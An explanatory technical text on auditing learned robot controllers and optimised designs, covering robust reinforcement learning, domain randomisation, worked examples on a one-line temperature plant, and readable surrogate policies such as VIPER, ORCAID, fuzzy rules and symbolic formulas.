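# Using explanations to find where learned controllers and designs will fail

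## Learned controllers and designs, and what it means for them to fail

A controller is a rule that turns measurements of a system into commands for that system. Examples include a thermostat and the software that keeps a drone level. Engineers traditionally derived such rules by hand from a mathematical model, so anyone who understood the model could understand the rule. Today an optimiser often fits the rule to data instead, usually as a neural network, and nobody can tell how the result will behave by reading its weights. Optimisers now also use data to choose engineering designs, such as the shape of a part or the settings of a process.

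A learned controller or design can have an excellent average score and still fail badly in particular conditions. An audit is a planned examination that produces claims about where the controller or design fails, with evidence for each claim. Auditors can use explanation methods, such as making a readable copy of the controller or scoring how much each input mattered, to decide where to look for failures. They then need to test whether it fails there.

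A controller's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to the action it takes ("policy" and "controller" are interchangeable here). The plant is the physical or simulated system that the controller acts on. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues, 2026), the policy is a neural network with three hidden layers. It takes in readings of the robot's own motion, a height scan of the ground with the trail marked on it, and an operator's command to stand. Fifty times a second, it outputs targets for the rear wheel's speed, the fork angle and two joints in the torso. The plant is everything the policy acts on through those targets, including the motors, frame, tyres, roots and mud.

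The policy and plant form a closed loop, in which each action changes the controller's next input. If a steering correction comes slightly late, the bicycle is still leaning when the controller makes its next decision. Small errors can therefore cancel out or build on each other, and examining decisions one at a time will not show which happens.

The usual mathematical frame is the Markov decision process. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, builds it from a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each transition, a distribution over starting states, and transition probabilities $P$, where $P(s,a,s')$ is the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. $P$ is the plant in mathematical form. A policy $\pi$ may in general use the whole history of states and actions and may choose at random; the simplest kind looks only at the current state and always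 gives the same action there. Its score is the expected discounted return

$$R(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

That expectation depends on both $\pi$ and $P$, which together determine the state distribution, meaning which states the loop visits and how often. With worn tyres on the bicycle, the same policy will lead to different states. The return is an average over the states the loop visits, so a state that is almost never visited barely affects it. Grand-Clément points out that a policy can be optimal for a given starting distribution without taking good actions in states that it never reaches from there. A disturbance that pushes the system into one of those states therefore tests behaviour that training never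 shaped.

### How policies and designs come out of data

In reinforcement learning, the policy acts and collects reward, and an algorithm shifts it towards the actions that earned more. Trial and error can damage hardware, so most of the trials are run in simulation. Jenelten and colleagues trained on 1,000 randomised patches of simulated terrain containing over 46 kilometres of track. The robot then rode a real trail in Zurich at an average of 3.26 metres per second.

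Imitation learning does not use a reward. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) describes it as learning a policy from situations paired with decisions, so that the policy mimics those decisions and generalises to situations outside the set. The decisions can come from a person or from another policy. Researchers make readable copies of opaque controllers by training a readable policy to imitate the controller's decisions.

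Offline reinforcement learning still uses a reward, but it trains the policy on a fixed data set collected by an earlier policy instead of running new trials. The new policy may take actions that the earlier one seldom took, and the data then contain little evidence about their effects. In *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025) count this distribution shift, the mismatch between the data and the conditions of use, among the key challenges of offline reinforcement learning. Another method is to fit a model of the plant to data and optimise the policy against that model, but the optimiser can then exploit the model's errors too.

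A learned design is a shape, a set of parameters or a set of rules that an optimiser has chosen from data. For an aerofoil, one airflow simulation can take hours, so the engineer fits a fast approximation to a limited number of runs and uses the optimiser to search the approximation. The finished aerofoil has no policy because it doesn't observe or decide anything, but it still has operating conditions, and it can perform well at the airspeeds in the data and badly at others.

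A controller's failure is usually an event in the closed loop, such as a robot falling or a temperature passing a limit. A design fails when it misses a requirement under some load or wind condition. A failure regime is a describable set of conditions in which failures are much more frequent than elsewhere. For example, "descending on wet roots above four metres per second" would be one if the failure counts confirmed it.

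Training scores are a poor guide to whether a controller will fail. In *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), the task is to swing a pole up from hanging and balance it on a moving cart. Policies trained in one fixed simulation had a lower training loss than policies trained with the physical parameters varied by up to 10%, as one would expect with less variation. But on the physical cart, the controller from the fixed simulation failed to swing the pole anywhere near upright.

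### Training for the worst case

One remedy is to put the unpleasant conditions into training. Suppose the designer does not know the plant exactly, only that it lies somewhere in a set $\mathcal{P}$ of plausible plants. This is the uncertainty set. Robust learning looks for the policy that solves

$$\sup_{\pi}\;\inf_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\;R(\pi,P).$$

The inner part finds the plant in $\mathcal{P}$ on which a fixed policy has the lowest expected return. The outer part picks the policy for which that lowest return is highest. Grand-Clément gives a simple way to build $\mathcal{P}$, which is to estimate the transition probabilities from logged data and then include every plant whose probabilities lie within some distance of the estimates. The distance is adjusted for the number of observations behind each estimate. He also gives the common reading of the objective as a zero-sum game in which the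 designer chooses the policy and an adversary chooses the plant.

Two of his results matter to an auditor. First, the inner problem alone can be intractable. For a general convex set of plants, deciding whether a fixed policy's worst-case return falls below a given level may be NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known or expected. Second, the best robust policy may need memory. In his example, one action leads to a good state and the other to a bad one, and the designer does not know which is which. A policy that uses only the current state can do no better than toss a coin every time. A policy with memory tosses a coin once, then uses the resulting state to choose correctly from then on. With $\gamma=0.9$, his formulas give a worst-case return of about 2.37 without memory and about 4.29 with it. A readable copy that uses only the current state could not reproduce the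 policy with memory.

Designers usually make the calculation tractable by assuming that the uncertainty set is rectangular. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as assuming that the uncertainty at each state-action pair is independent of the uncertainty at every other pair. This is often physically unrealistic. A worn motor is weak in every posture, but a rectangular set also includes machines whose motor is weak in one posture and healthy in the next. The designer may therefore sacrifice performance to protect against machines that cannot exist.

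The worst-case idea is older than reinforcement learning. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) traces it from robust control, which deals with worst-case changes to a system's dynamics, to robust Markov decision processes. Researchers could solve these for small problems with a table of states. For neural-network policies, they approximate the solution in two main ways.

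Adversarial training implements the game with a second learner that disturbs the first during training. In one version, the second learner acts on chosen joints of the robot; in another, it adds its own action to the policy's. Domain randomisation is simpler. It repeatedly draws a plant from the set and trains on it. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) distinguishes the two by timing, with the adversary crafting a disturbance at every step and domain randomisation setting the parameters at the start of each episode.

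They also differ in what they optimise. *RRLS* (2024), a test suite for robust reinforcement learning, writes domain randomisation as maximising the expected return averaged over the set,

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{P})}\left[R(\pi,P)\right],$$

with $\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{P})$ the uniform distribution on it (in the notation used above). There is no worst case in this formula. A condition that makes up one percent of the draws carries one percent of the weight, however badly it ends. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) calls such averaging unacceptable in many real settings where safety or regulation demands good performance in conditions that would have little weight in the average. The choice of objective can matter even with the set held fixed. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model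 Misspecification* (2019) reports training a domain-randomised agent on the same perturbed environments as a worst-case agent; the worst-case agent did significantly better on both cart-pole balancing and pendulum swing-up.

Whichever objective the designer picks, it protects only against the conditions in the set. That protection can be substantial. *GzDRL* (2026) compares two policies for a quadrotor balancing a pole, one trained with fixed physical parameters and the other with mass, inertia and motor response times rescaled by factors between 0.9 and 1.1. The fixed-parameter policy scored higher in training, 428 against 398, but over 1,000 episodes with varied dynamics it averaged 440 and the other averaged 643. The spreads were wide (standard deviations of 176 and 232, if that is what the plus-or-minus figures are). This is decent evidence for randomising over changes of about that size,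 but it doesn't show how either policy would handle a motor at half strength.

Ranges that narrow are not unusual. *A Trainable CPG Framework for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) varies ground friction widely, from 0.40 to 1.25, but the robot's actuator strength only from 0.90 to 1.10. Any claim that the resulting controller is "robust" has to state those ranges.

Widening all the training ranges does not solve the problem. In *HORIZON*, Bai, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that a quadruped policy exposed to very wide ranges from the start mostly fell over, and so produced little experience to learn from. They therefore widened the ranges in stages and stepped back whenever training collapsed. The policy that did best on the combined test succeeded in 69.3% of trials with actuation shifted beyond realistic limits and 92.1% with mass shifted, but in only 36.8% when all seven groups of physical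 conditions shifted together. The test is deliberately harsher than real operation, so the 36.8% does not predict field performance, but it shows that single-factor results can be a poor guide to how a policy handles combinations.

A range can also cover the wrong values, and Danesh and colleagues describe how this affects a quadruped. If the designer sets the payload mass too high, the policy learns to hold the robot's body too high and the robot tips over. If the mass is too low, the robot crouches and risks striking the ground with its feet. If the friction is too high, the policy relies on grip that the real floor does not have. They give no failure rates for these cases, but they point out that ordinary validation in simulation misses all of them because the robot still walks there.

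Some conditions never enter the set because the simulator cannot represent them. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) show in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* that randomising a simulator's parameters amounts to adding extra torque at the joints, in forms fixed by the simulator's equations. A policy transfers to the real robot only if the mismatch between simulator and robot takes one of those forms. Gearbox hysteresis may not, in which case widening the existing parameter ranges will not cover it. They instead draw the extra torque from small random neural networks, which can produce many more forms.

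### Two things called a surrogate, and two called robustness

The word "surrogate" is used differently in machine learning and engineering. Saulières uses it for a readable substitute, such as a decision tree, for an agent's opaque policy. Engineers have long used it for a fast approximation to a slow simulation, like the one in the aerofoil example. Here, "surrogate policy" means the readable imitation of the controller, and "learned system model" means the fast approximation of the system. Errors in a surrogate policy lead to wrong predictions of what the controller will do, while errors in a learned system model lead to wrong predictions of what will happen afterwards. An audit may use both, but the accuracy of one is not evidence that the other is accurate.

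"Robustness" has two meanings, and both appear in papers about the same controllers. In control theory, a robust controller keeps the closed loop stable, or keeps its performance acceptable, when the plant changes. In the other sense, robustness is a property of the policy alone, and a robust policy gives similar actions in nearby states. According to Saulières, users of VIPER, an algorithm that trains a decision tree to imitate a neural-network policy, check the tree's robustness by comparing its action in a state with its actions in nearby states. They check stability (whether the system eventually reaches its goal) and correctness (whether the pole ever falls) separately. These separate checks are needed because a policy that gives the same useless action for every observation passes the nearby-states check perfectly.

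Disturbances also differ in where they enter. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) distinguishes a change in how often each state occurs from a change in how states produce observations, such as when a sensor drifts. The robust objective above covers a third kind, a change in how the plant responds to an action.

### A controller that fits on one line

A plant with a single number for its state is enough to show how these ideas interact. Let $x$ be the deviation of some temperature from its target, $u$ the controller's action, and $x'$ the deviation one step later:

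$$x' = 1.2x + bu.$$

Left alone, the deviation grows by 20% a step. The number $b$ is the strength of the actuator, nominally 1. The controller is $u=-x$, which pushes back in proportion to the deviation. Substituting it into the plant gives the closed loop

$$x' = (1.2-b)\,x.$$

Each step multiplies the deviation by $1.2-b$, so the deviation shrinks toward zero when $|1.2-b|<1$, or $0.2<b<2.2$. An actuator that has lost more than 80% of its nominal strength is too weak to stabilize the plant.

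| Actuator strength $b$ | Multiplier per step | Size of a deviation of 1 after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.0000001 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.03 |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.15 | 1.05 | 1.63 |
| 2.3 | −1.1 | 2.59, having changed sign at every step |

Finding where a controller will fail requires knowing the plant, even when the controller is easy to read. The controller $u=-x$ is very simple, and a surrogate policy could copy it without error, but the failure boundaries at 0.2 and 2.2 also depend on the 1.2 in the plant. Suppose the plant were $x'=0.9x+bu$ instead, with a nominal $b$ of 0.7. In normal operation the closed loop would still be $x'=0.2x$. But this plant settles without control, so losing the actuator altogether would only slow it down. The controller and its normal behaviour are the same for both plants, but the failure boundaries are different.

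The nearby-states check does not help either. If the reading of $x$ changes by 0.01, the action changes by 0.01 whatever $b$ is, so the action varies just as smoothly at $b=0.15$, where the temperature runs away.

The example also shows how designing for the average case differs from designing for the worst case. Suppose the designer can tune the gain $k$ in $u=-kx$, with $b=1$ in 99% of episodes and $b=0.15$ in the rest. Minimising the average squared deviation one step ahead gives $k=1.2\,\mathbb{E}[b]/\mathbb{E}[b^2]$, or about 1.20. The healthy plant then returns to target almost at once, but the weak plant's deviation grows by about 2% a step. Minimising the larger of the two one-step deviations gives $k\approx 2.09$, and both deviations then shrink by about 11% a step. This stabilises the weak plant but makes the healthy one slower to return to target, and whether that is worthwhile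 depends on how much harm a runaway would do. Had the designer varied $b$ only between 0.9 and 1.1, as the quadruped study did with actuator strength, the original $u=-x$ would have appeared to work well in every episode.

### What an audit has to fix first

An auditor needs to define failure before seeing the results, because otherwise people can pick whichever boundary suits them. In the plant above, if failure means instability, $u=-x$ fails below $b=0.2$, an 80% loss of strength. If the requirement is that a deviation shrink to a tenth of its size within ten steps, the multiplier must be no larger than about 0.79, and the same controller fails below $b\approx 0.41$, a 59% loss.

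The auditor should also specify the operating conditions, including which quantities vary, over what ranges, and in which combinations. The ranges should come from what the machine will meet in service rather than default to the designer's training ranges, because training had no chance to correct failures outside those. The auditor should also say whether the claim is about the average over these conditions or the worst point in them. A worst-case claim is much harder to establish and, given Grand-Clément's hardness result, may be infeasible for a complicated plant. In that case, the auditor should claim only "the worst found in so many trials".

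The methods an auditor can use depend on their access to the policy. Some auditors can only send in observations and read the resulting actions, while others have the weights and can compute how the action responds to each input. Neither kind of access includes access to the plant. An auditor with only logs of normal operation sees $x'=0.2x$ and cannot tell whether the plant needs its actuator. To find out, the auditor has to try an action the controller would not have chosen, either on the real system or on a simulator accurate enough to replace it, and must get permission for this before the work starts.

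## Training a readable copy of the controller

An auditor who can query a controller can train a readable copy of it, called a surrogate policy. The obvious method, behavioural cloning, is to record what the controller observes and does in normal operation, then fit a small model such as a decision tree to the recording. This treats every recorded decision as a separate example and ignores the closed loop, in which the copy's actions determine which states it meets once it is in control.

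Suppose the copy picks a wrong action in one in a thousand recorded states, and any wrong action takes it into states that are not in the recording. The chance that it gets through 1,000 steps without an error is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. If it never returns to the recorded states after its first error, it will spend an average of 368 of the 1,000 steps in unfamiliar states. Its error rate there could be anything, because the one-in-a-thousand rate applies only to states that the original visits.

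The temperature plant from the previous section, $x'=1.2x+u$ with the controller $u=-x$, shows how a copy can fail in states missing from the recording. Suppose the recording covers deviations between −1 and 1, and the copy is a tree whose outermost leaf, fitted to deviations between 0.8 and 1, outputs −0.9. The tree also uses that leaf for every deviation above 1. If a disturbance pushes the deviation to 5, the original controller brings it down to 1 and then to 0.2. The copy outputs −0.9, so the deviation rises to 5.1, then 5.22, and keeps growing. The same happens with the copy for any deviation above 4.5.

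How much a copy's small errors matter depends on the plant. Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, copied policies into linear models on two standard test tasks. In the first, the controller balances a pole on a cart, and small errors compound quickly. The second is Mountain Car, in which a weak car rocks back and forth to get out of a valley. Small errors have little effect there, and plain cloning was enough.

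The standard remedy is DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011. The first round is ordinary cloning. In each later round, the copy controls the plant, and the original policy supplies the action it would have taken in every state the copy reached. The algorithm adds these state-action pairs to the earlier data and refits the copy. In the temperature example, a runaway would add the pairs (5.1, −5.1) and (5.22, −5.22), and the next tree could have a leaf for them.

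DAgger needs a plant that can survive being run by a bad copy, usually a simulator, and an original controller the auditor can query at will. The copy learns about the states it reaches under the conditions of the rollouts. If every rollout has a healthy actuator, the copy may be quite wrong about what the controller does when the actuator is weak. An auditor who suspects a failure there has to weaken the actuator while collecting the data.

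### VIPER, line by line

DAgger gives every disagreement the same importance. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, found that this made their decision trees much larger than necessary, because the trees spent leaves on decisions that hardly affected the outcome. Their algorithm, VIPER, is now eight years old, but later papers still use it as the point of comparison. It works as follows:

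1. Start with an empty data set $\mathcal{D}$, and use the original policy $\pi^*$ as the first "copy".
2. Run the current copy in the closed loop for $M$ episodes and record every state it visits.
3. Label each of these states with the action that $\pi^*$ would take there.
4. Add the labelled states to $\mathcal{D}$, keeping everything from earlier rounds.
5. Draw a new training set from $\mathcal{D}$, picking each state with probability proportional to a weight $w(s)$.
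6. Fit a new decision tree to this training set with CART, a standard algorithm that repeatedly splits the data at a threshold on one input. Go back to step 2 with the new tree.
7. After $N$ rounds, compare all $N$ trees in validation and keep the best.

Apart from the choice of a tree, step 5 is what separates this from DAgger. The weight is

$$w(s)=V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a).$$

Here $V(s)$ is the original's return from state $s$ onwards, and $Q(s,a)$ is the return if the first action is $a$ and the original takes over afterwards. The weight is therefore the most that a single wrong action in $s$ can reduce the return. For a lander with three possible actions, the values high above the ground might be 100, 99 and 98, which gives a weight of 2. Just before touchdown they might be 100, 95 and 0, which gives a weight of 100, so VIPER draws that state 50 times as often. If all actions are equally good,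 the weight is zero and the state drops out of the training set.

VIPER weights each state as if the tree would make the worst possible error there. If the tree's only mistake near touchdown is to choose the action worth 95, VIPER still weights that state as if the mistake would lose 100 points.

When a policy has no $Q$-function, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability that the policy assigns to each action. For a policy trained to maximise return plus entropy, this equals the $Q$-value up to scaling and a constant for each state. For other policies, it mostly measures how strongly the policy prefers one action, which may not reflect how much a mistake would reduce the return.

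### The two bounds

The theory applies to Q-DAgger, a version of the algorithm that puts the weight directly into the loss. Let $J(\pi)$ be the cost of a policy (its return with the sign reversed) over an episode of $T$ steps, and $\hat\pi$ the best copy from $N$ rounds. The guarantees for DAgger and Q-DAgger are

$$\text{DAgger:}\quad J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+u\,T\,\varepsilon_N+\tilde O(1),$$

$$\text{Q-DAgger:}\quad J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T\,\varepsilon_N+\tilde O(1).$$

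The number $u$ is the most return that one wrong action can lose anywhere. The last term stays roughly constant as episodes get longer. In both lines, $\varepsilon_N$ is the average training loss of the best single model in the class, over the states collected in all rounds, but the two methods use different losses. DAgger counts disagreements, while Q-DAgger multiplies each disagreement by $w(s)$.

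The factor $u$ is therefore now part of the loss and applies separately in each state. When a pole falls, the controller loses all the remaining reward, so $u$ can be as large as $T$, and DAgger's bound grows with $T^2$ however well the copy performs. Q-DAgger's bound grows only with $T$, provided the copy is accurate in the states where an error loses a lot of reward. This bound rests on the fact that the gap in return between the copy and the original exactly equals $T$ times the average loss over the states the copy visits, when the loss in each state is the return given up by the copy's actual choice there.

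Neither bound covers the trees that VIPER produces. The proof requires a convex loss, and the loss of a decision tree is not convex, so Bastani and colleagues present the tree version as a heuristic. The theorem also requires an impractical number of rounds $N$, on the order of $w_{\max}^2T^2$, where $w_{\max}$ bounds the weighted loss. With $T = 200$ steps and one point per step, that is about 1.6 billion rounds before constants and logarithms, whereas Bastani and colleagues ran 80 for Atari Pong.

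### When the closer match is the worse controller

A small decision problem in the same paper shows why the weight matters. The states form a row from $s_{-k}$ to $s_k$, and the controller starts in the middle. The right end gives a reward of $T-\alpha$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The left end gives no reward, but a downward exit one step before it gives a reward of $T$. The original policy moves left and takes the exit.

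Now suppose that only two copies are available, "always left" and "always right". With $k=9$, $T=30$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the results are:

| Policy | Decisions that match the original | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 of 10 | 30 |
| Always left | 9 of 10 | 0 |
| Always right | 1 of 10 | 29.5 |

A learner that counts disagreements selects "always left" because it makes only one mistake, even though it misses the exit and earns nothing. Using the value of each action leads the learner to select "always right" instead.

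"Always right" is clearly the better controller to deploy, but it describes the original very badly, because the original goes left. An auditor who read this copy would have no reason to check the floor on the left, even if it were weak. VIPER's weighting helps produce a controller to deploy, and an auditor should not assume that it also produces an accurate description of the original.

The weights can also hide failures from an audit, because they usually come from the original controller's own value estimates. A controller may fail in a state because it wrongly learned that the state was harmless. The state's weight is then close to zero, and VIPER leaves it out of the training set. An auditor can guard against this by training a second copy without weights and checking where the two copies differ.

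### How large the trees become

On a version of Atari Pong that supplies the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle instead of pixels, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes for a perfect score of 21, while DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger 3,459. For a draw, they needed 31 and 127. Going from 20 to 21 therefore took VIPER 642 extra nodes. On cart-pole, the pole-balancing task, a tree of three nodes (one question with two possible answers) was enough for the maximum score.

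Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot with 17 inputs and six motor commands, is much harder. Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree with 9,757 nodes and a return of 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the neural network.

A three-node tree is easy to read. A tree of 769 nodes has 385 leaves and takes more than six hours to read at a minute per leaf. The half-cheetah tree has 4,879 leaves, which would take two working weeks, and no reader could remember them all. An auditor can still follow the path for one particular state, because it is a short list of comparisons. But to find a failure regime, the auditor needs to see which decisions belong together over many states, and that is hard to see in a list of thousands of leaves, each covering a small region of states. Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because a computer can verify them, and a computer can handle far larger trees than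 a person can read.

The trees grow so large on robots because each leaf outputs a constant. To copy $u=-x$ between −1 and 1 with an error of at most 0.05, such a tree needs 20 leaves, and each further input that affects the action multiplies that number. The jumps between constants also change how the closed loop behaves. The leaf for deviations between 0 and 0.1 outputs −0.05 and the leaf for deviations between −0.1 and 0 outputs 0.05, so the temperature keeps jumping across the target and never settles. A linear formula can copy $u=-x$ with one coefficient, and most of the newer methods put a linear formula in each leaf.

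### Oblique rules with linear actions

*ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) changes the ordinary decision tree in two ways. First, it uses oblique splits, which test a weighted sum of inputs, $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}\le b$, and can therefore represent a diagonal boundary directly. An ordinary tree tests one input at a time ("is the speed above 2?"), so it can only approximate that boundary with a staircase. Second, each leaf in ORCAID has its own linear formula for each motor command.

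The method first runs the original controller and groups the visited states into clusters. It then samples the clusters evenly, adds noise to their centres, and records the original's action at each new point. Sampling evenly keeps the most visited states from dominating the fit, and the noise adds training points near the usual path. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.15 for the simpler tasks, on inputs scaled from 0 to 1, and 0.01 for half-cheetah.

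To find a split, ORCAID first compresses the inputs into fewer dimensions. It then draws random planes through the data, fits a linear formula on each side of every plane, and keeps the plane with the smallest total squared error. If that error is too large, an evolutionary search adjusts the plane. The algorithm repeats this on both sides until the formulas fit well enough or the tree reaches its maximum depth.

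ORCAID makes the copy much easier to read by deleting inputs that barely affect a formula, merging neighbouring regions when one formula fits both, and simplifying the logical conditions that define the merged regions. These steps run inside a DAgger loop that keeps only the states where the copy and the original differ strongly. For Mountain Car, the result can be as short as two rules. If any of three linear conditions holds, the acceleration is $0.8x+0.4$; otherwise it is $0.6x-0.5v-0.9$, where $x$ is the position and $v$ the speed, both rescaled. This copy performs as well as the original.

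On harder tasks the results vary. The table gives the copy's return as a percentage of the original's, with the copy's size (roughly the number of coefficients and conditions) in brackets. The ordinary trees were trained in a DAgger loop but without VIPER's weights. Cubist is an older rule learner that splits on single inputs and also uses linear formulas.

| Task | ORCAID | Ordinary tree | Cubist |
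|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 90% (62) | 95% (2,384) | 101% (2,761) |
| Double pendulum | 103% (146) | 5% (4,147) | 69% (1,595) |
| Lunar lander | 90% (316) | 39% (4,099) | 88% (1,161) |
| Hopper | 89% (720) | 17% (4,238) | 86% (850) |
| Half-cheetah | 78% (3,215) | 47% (6,032) | 85% (7,500) |

The most striking row is the double pendulum, where ORCAID and Cubist had the same average action error on test data, but one kept the pendulum up while the other often failed to. Small errors in the wrong states can make a copy fail, so the next section considers several ways to judge fidelity.

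The ordinary half-cheetah tree's 47% is not comparable with VIPER's 96%, because the trees differ greatly in size and the two papers copied different neural networks. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues compute a tree's size by adding the number of inputs to each leaf's depth and summing over all the leaves. By that rule, a size of 6,032 means at most about 335 leaves, whereas VIPER's tree had 4,879. The rule also makes ordinary trees look bigger than they are. For example, a Mountain Car tree with one threshold and two constants has a size of 6.

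ORCAID seems to be the better form for continuous actions. Its swimmer copy is short enough to read in full, and a person could perhaps read the lander copy in an afternoon. The half-cheetah copy has over 3,000 parameters and loses a fifth of the return, so it is neither readable nor especially accurate. The paper's readability scores do not settle the matter, because language models, not people, assigned them.

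A rough copy can still help find weaknesses in the original controller. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues took individual rules from their copies, mirrored the conditions (such as by swapping left for right), and forced the original to follow the mirrored rule. If the return went up, the original had not learned the symmetry of its task properly. For the swimmer, the hopper and a single pendulum, copies with one split were often enough to reveal this weakness.

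### Locally linear rules that blend

ORCAID switches abruptly from one formula to the next at each boundary. Fuzzy rules avoid this by blending. Araballi, Khan and Mohan (2026), in *Distilling Deep Reinforcement Learning into Interpretable Fuzzy Rules*, group the states of a lunar lander into clusters and give each cluster $i$ a linear formula $f_i$ and a strength $\alpha_i(s)$, which is highest at the centre of the cluster and falls off around it. The action is the weighted average

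$$a(s)=\frac{\sum_i \alpha_i(s)\,f_i(s)}{\sum_i \alpha_i(s)}.$$

A tree with 16 leaves matched 60.1% of the original controller's actions. The copy matched 81.5% with 16 rules and 97.8% with four. Oddly, the larger copy did much worse. Araballi and colleagues suggest that 16 rules divide the states too finely and start to fit noise. But they had about 250 training examples per rule and only nine coefficients to fit for each motor command, so this explanation is not entirely convincing. The four-rule result suggests that the policy is close to linear over most of a landing. Fitting a single linear rule would have been a good test of this, but they did not try it.

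All the training data came from the original controller's flights, so the copy's errors could take it into states that the data doesn't cover, which is the problem DAgger was designed to solve. The copy's flight paths stayed close to the original's from ten shared starting points, but the paper doesn't report its return or how often it landed safely.

The published rules also show that a readable rule is easy to misread. One prescribes a side thrust of 0.71 for a lander that is left of its target, and the accompanying text calls this a strong correction to the right. Another prescribes −1.74 in a similar position, and the text also calls this a correction to the right. If the sign gives the direction, one of these descriptions must be wrong.

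### Small experts and symbolic expressions

Sparse mixtures of small experts, such as the recent SMoSE, are closely related to these rules. A simple router uses the state to select one of a few small controllers, which computes the action by itself. The reader needs to understand the router and each expert, but can study them one at a time. SMoSE trains the whole mixture by reinforcement learning, so it needs no existing controller to copy, though the same structure could also serve as a copy.

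Symbolic methods fit a single formula instead. SINDy-RL fits the policy's actions as a weighted sum of candidate terms from a library, such as $x$, $v$, $x^2$, $xv$ and $\sin\theta$, while pushing most weights to zero. It can fit sparse formulas for the plant and the reward in the same way. When the library contains the right terms, the formula may fit on one line.

A short formula can be dangerously wrong outside the range of its training data. Suppose the symbolic copy of a controller $u=-x$ is $u=-x+0.02x^3$. For deviations between −1 and 1, the error is at most 0.02, but at a deviation of 10 the original outputs −10 and the copy outputs +10. A tree repeats the value of its last leaf outside the data, whereas a polynomial's output can grow without limit. The auditor should therefore write the range of the training states next to the formula.

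Dispoto and colleagues use the simplest form, one linear score for each possible action. Their algorithm, EXPLAIN, learns from a fixed recording that includes the original's $Q$-values. It rewards the copy for choosing actions that the original values highly, and penalises differences between the copy's action probabilities and the original's. On the pole-balancing task, where many of the 100 available actions had the same effect, the reward for choosing highly valued actions raised the average return and reduced its spread. In a simulated trading task, the copy only compared the volumes of buy and sell orders at the best price, buying if the buy volume was larger and selling if the sell volume was larger.

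EXPLAIN is useful when the auditor has logs but cannot keep querying the controller. It can identify which recorded errors badly hurt performance, but it has no labels for states outside the recording. This limitation shows in its theoretical guarantee, where the penalty for differing from the original controller carries the factor $\gamma/\bigl(2(1-\gamma)^3\bigr)$, which is 495,000 for a discount factor of 0.99. To guarantee a loss of at most 1 point out of a possible 100, the action probabilities would have to agree to within about 0.0014 in every state.

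### Recovering a cost function

The forms so far describe which action the controller takes. Inverse optimal control, or inverse reinforcement learning, looks for a cost function that those actions would minimise. This function can be much shorter than the policy. It may also expose an omission. For example, if the recovered function has no term for motor temperature, the auditor has a reason to test long climbs.

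The temperature controller is simple enough to do this by hand. Assume that the cost is the sum of $qx^2+ru^2$ over all steps. For a plant $x'=ax+bu$, the best controller is $u=-kx$ with

$$k=\frac{abp}{r+b^2p},\qquad p=q+a^2p-abpk,$$

where $p$ is the total future cost of a deviation of 1. Putting in $a=1.2$, $b=1$ and the observed $k=1$ gives $p=5r$ and then $q=3.8r$. The controller acts as if a squared deviation cost 3.8 times as much as a squared action of the same size.

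That answer depends on the plant. The previous section described a second plant, $x'=0.9x+0.7u$, on which the same controller behaved the same way in normal operation. For that plant, the ratio is about 5.9. An auditor who uses the wrong plant model will recover the wrong cost function and will not be able to detect the mistake from the controller's logs.

Sometimes no cost function of the assumed form makes the controller optimal. The gain of 2.09, which protected the first plant against a weak actuator, overshoots the target when the actuator is healthy, and no choice of $q\ge 0$ and $r>0$ makes that optimal. The designer had good reason to choose this gain because the actuator's strength was uncertain, but this cost function cannot represent that uncertainty. An algorithm that always returns an answer would return the nearest cost function, which would make a cautious design look clumsy.

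### Controllers that are readable from the start

With all of these copies, the auditor can't be sure that the original controller does the same thing. In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023) avoid this problem by training a readable controller directly. They argue that an explanation of an opaque controller can be wrong in some part of the state space, and that this is unacceptable in driving.

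Training a tree directly is difficult because reinforcement learning usually follows gradients, and a hard threshold has no useful gradient. Moving the threshold slightly changes nothing for most states. Earlier researchers trained a soft tree, in which every node mixes all the inputs and sends the state partly left and partly right, and hardened it afterwards. The hardened tree was a different controller and often performed worse.

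Paleja and colleagues harden the tree at every step of training instead. Consider a node with weights 2 and 1 on two inputs and an offset of 1. The soft version computes $2x_1+x_2-1$. The hard version keeps only the input with the largest weight and tests whether $2x_1-1>0$, or $x_1>0.5$. The tree chooses its action with this hard test, while the training algorithm computes the gradient as if the choices had been soft. The gradient is only approximate, but the engineer later reads the same tree that earned the reward in training. Each leaf contains a linear formula that uses only a few inputs.

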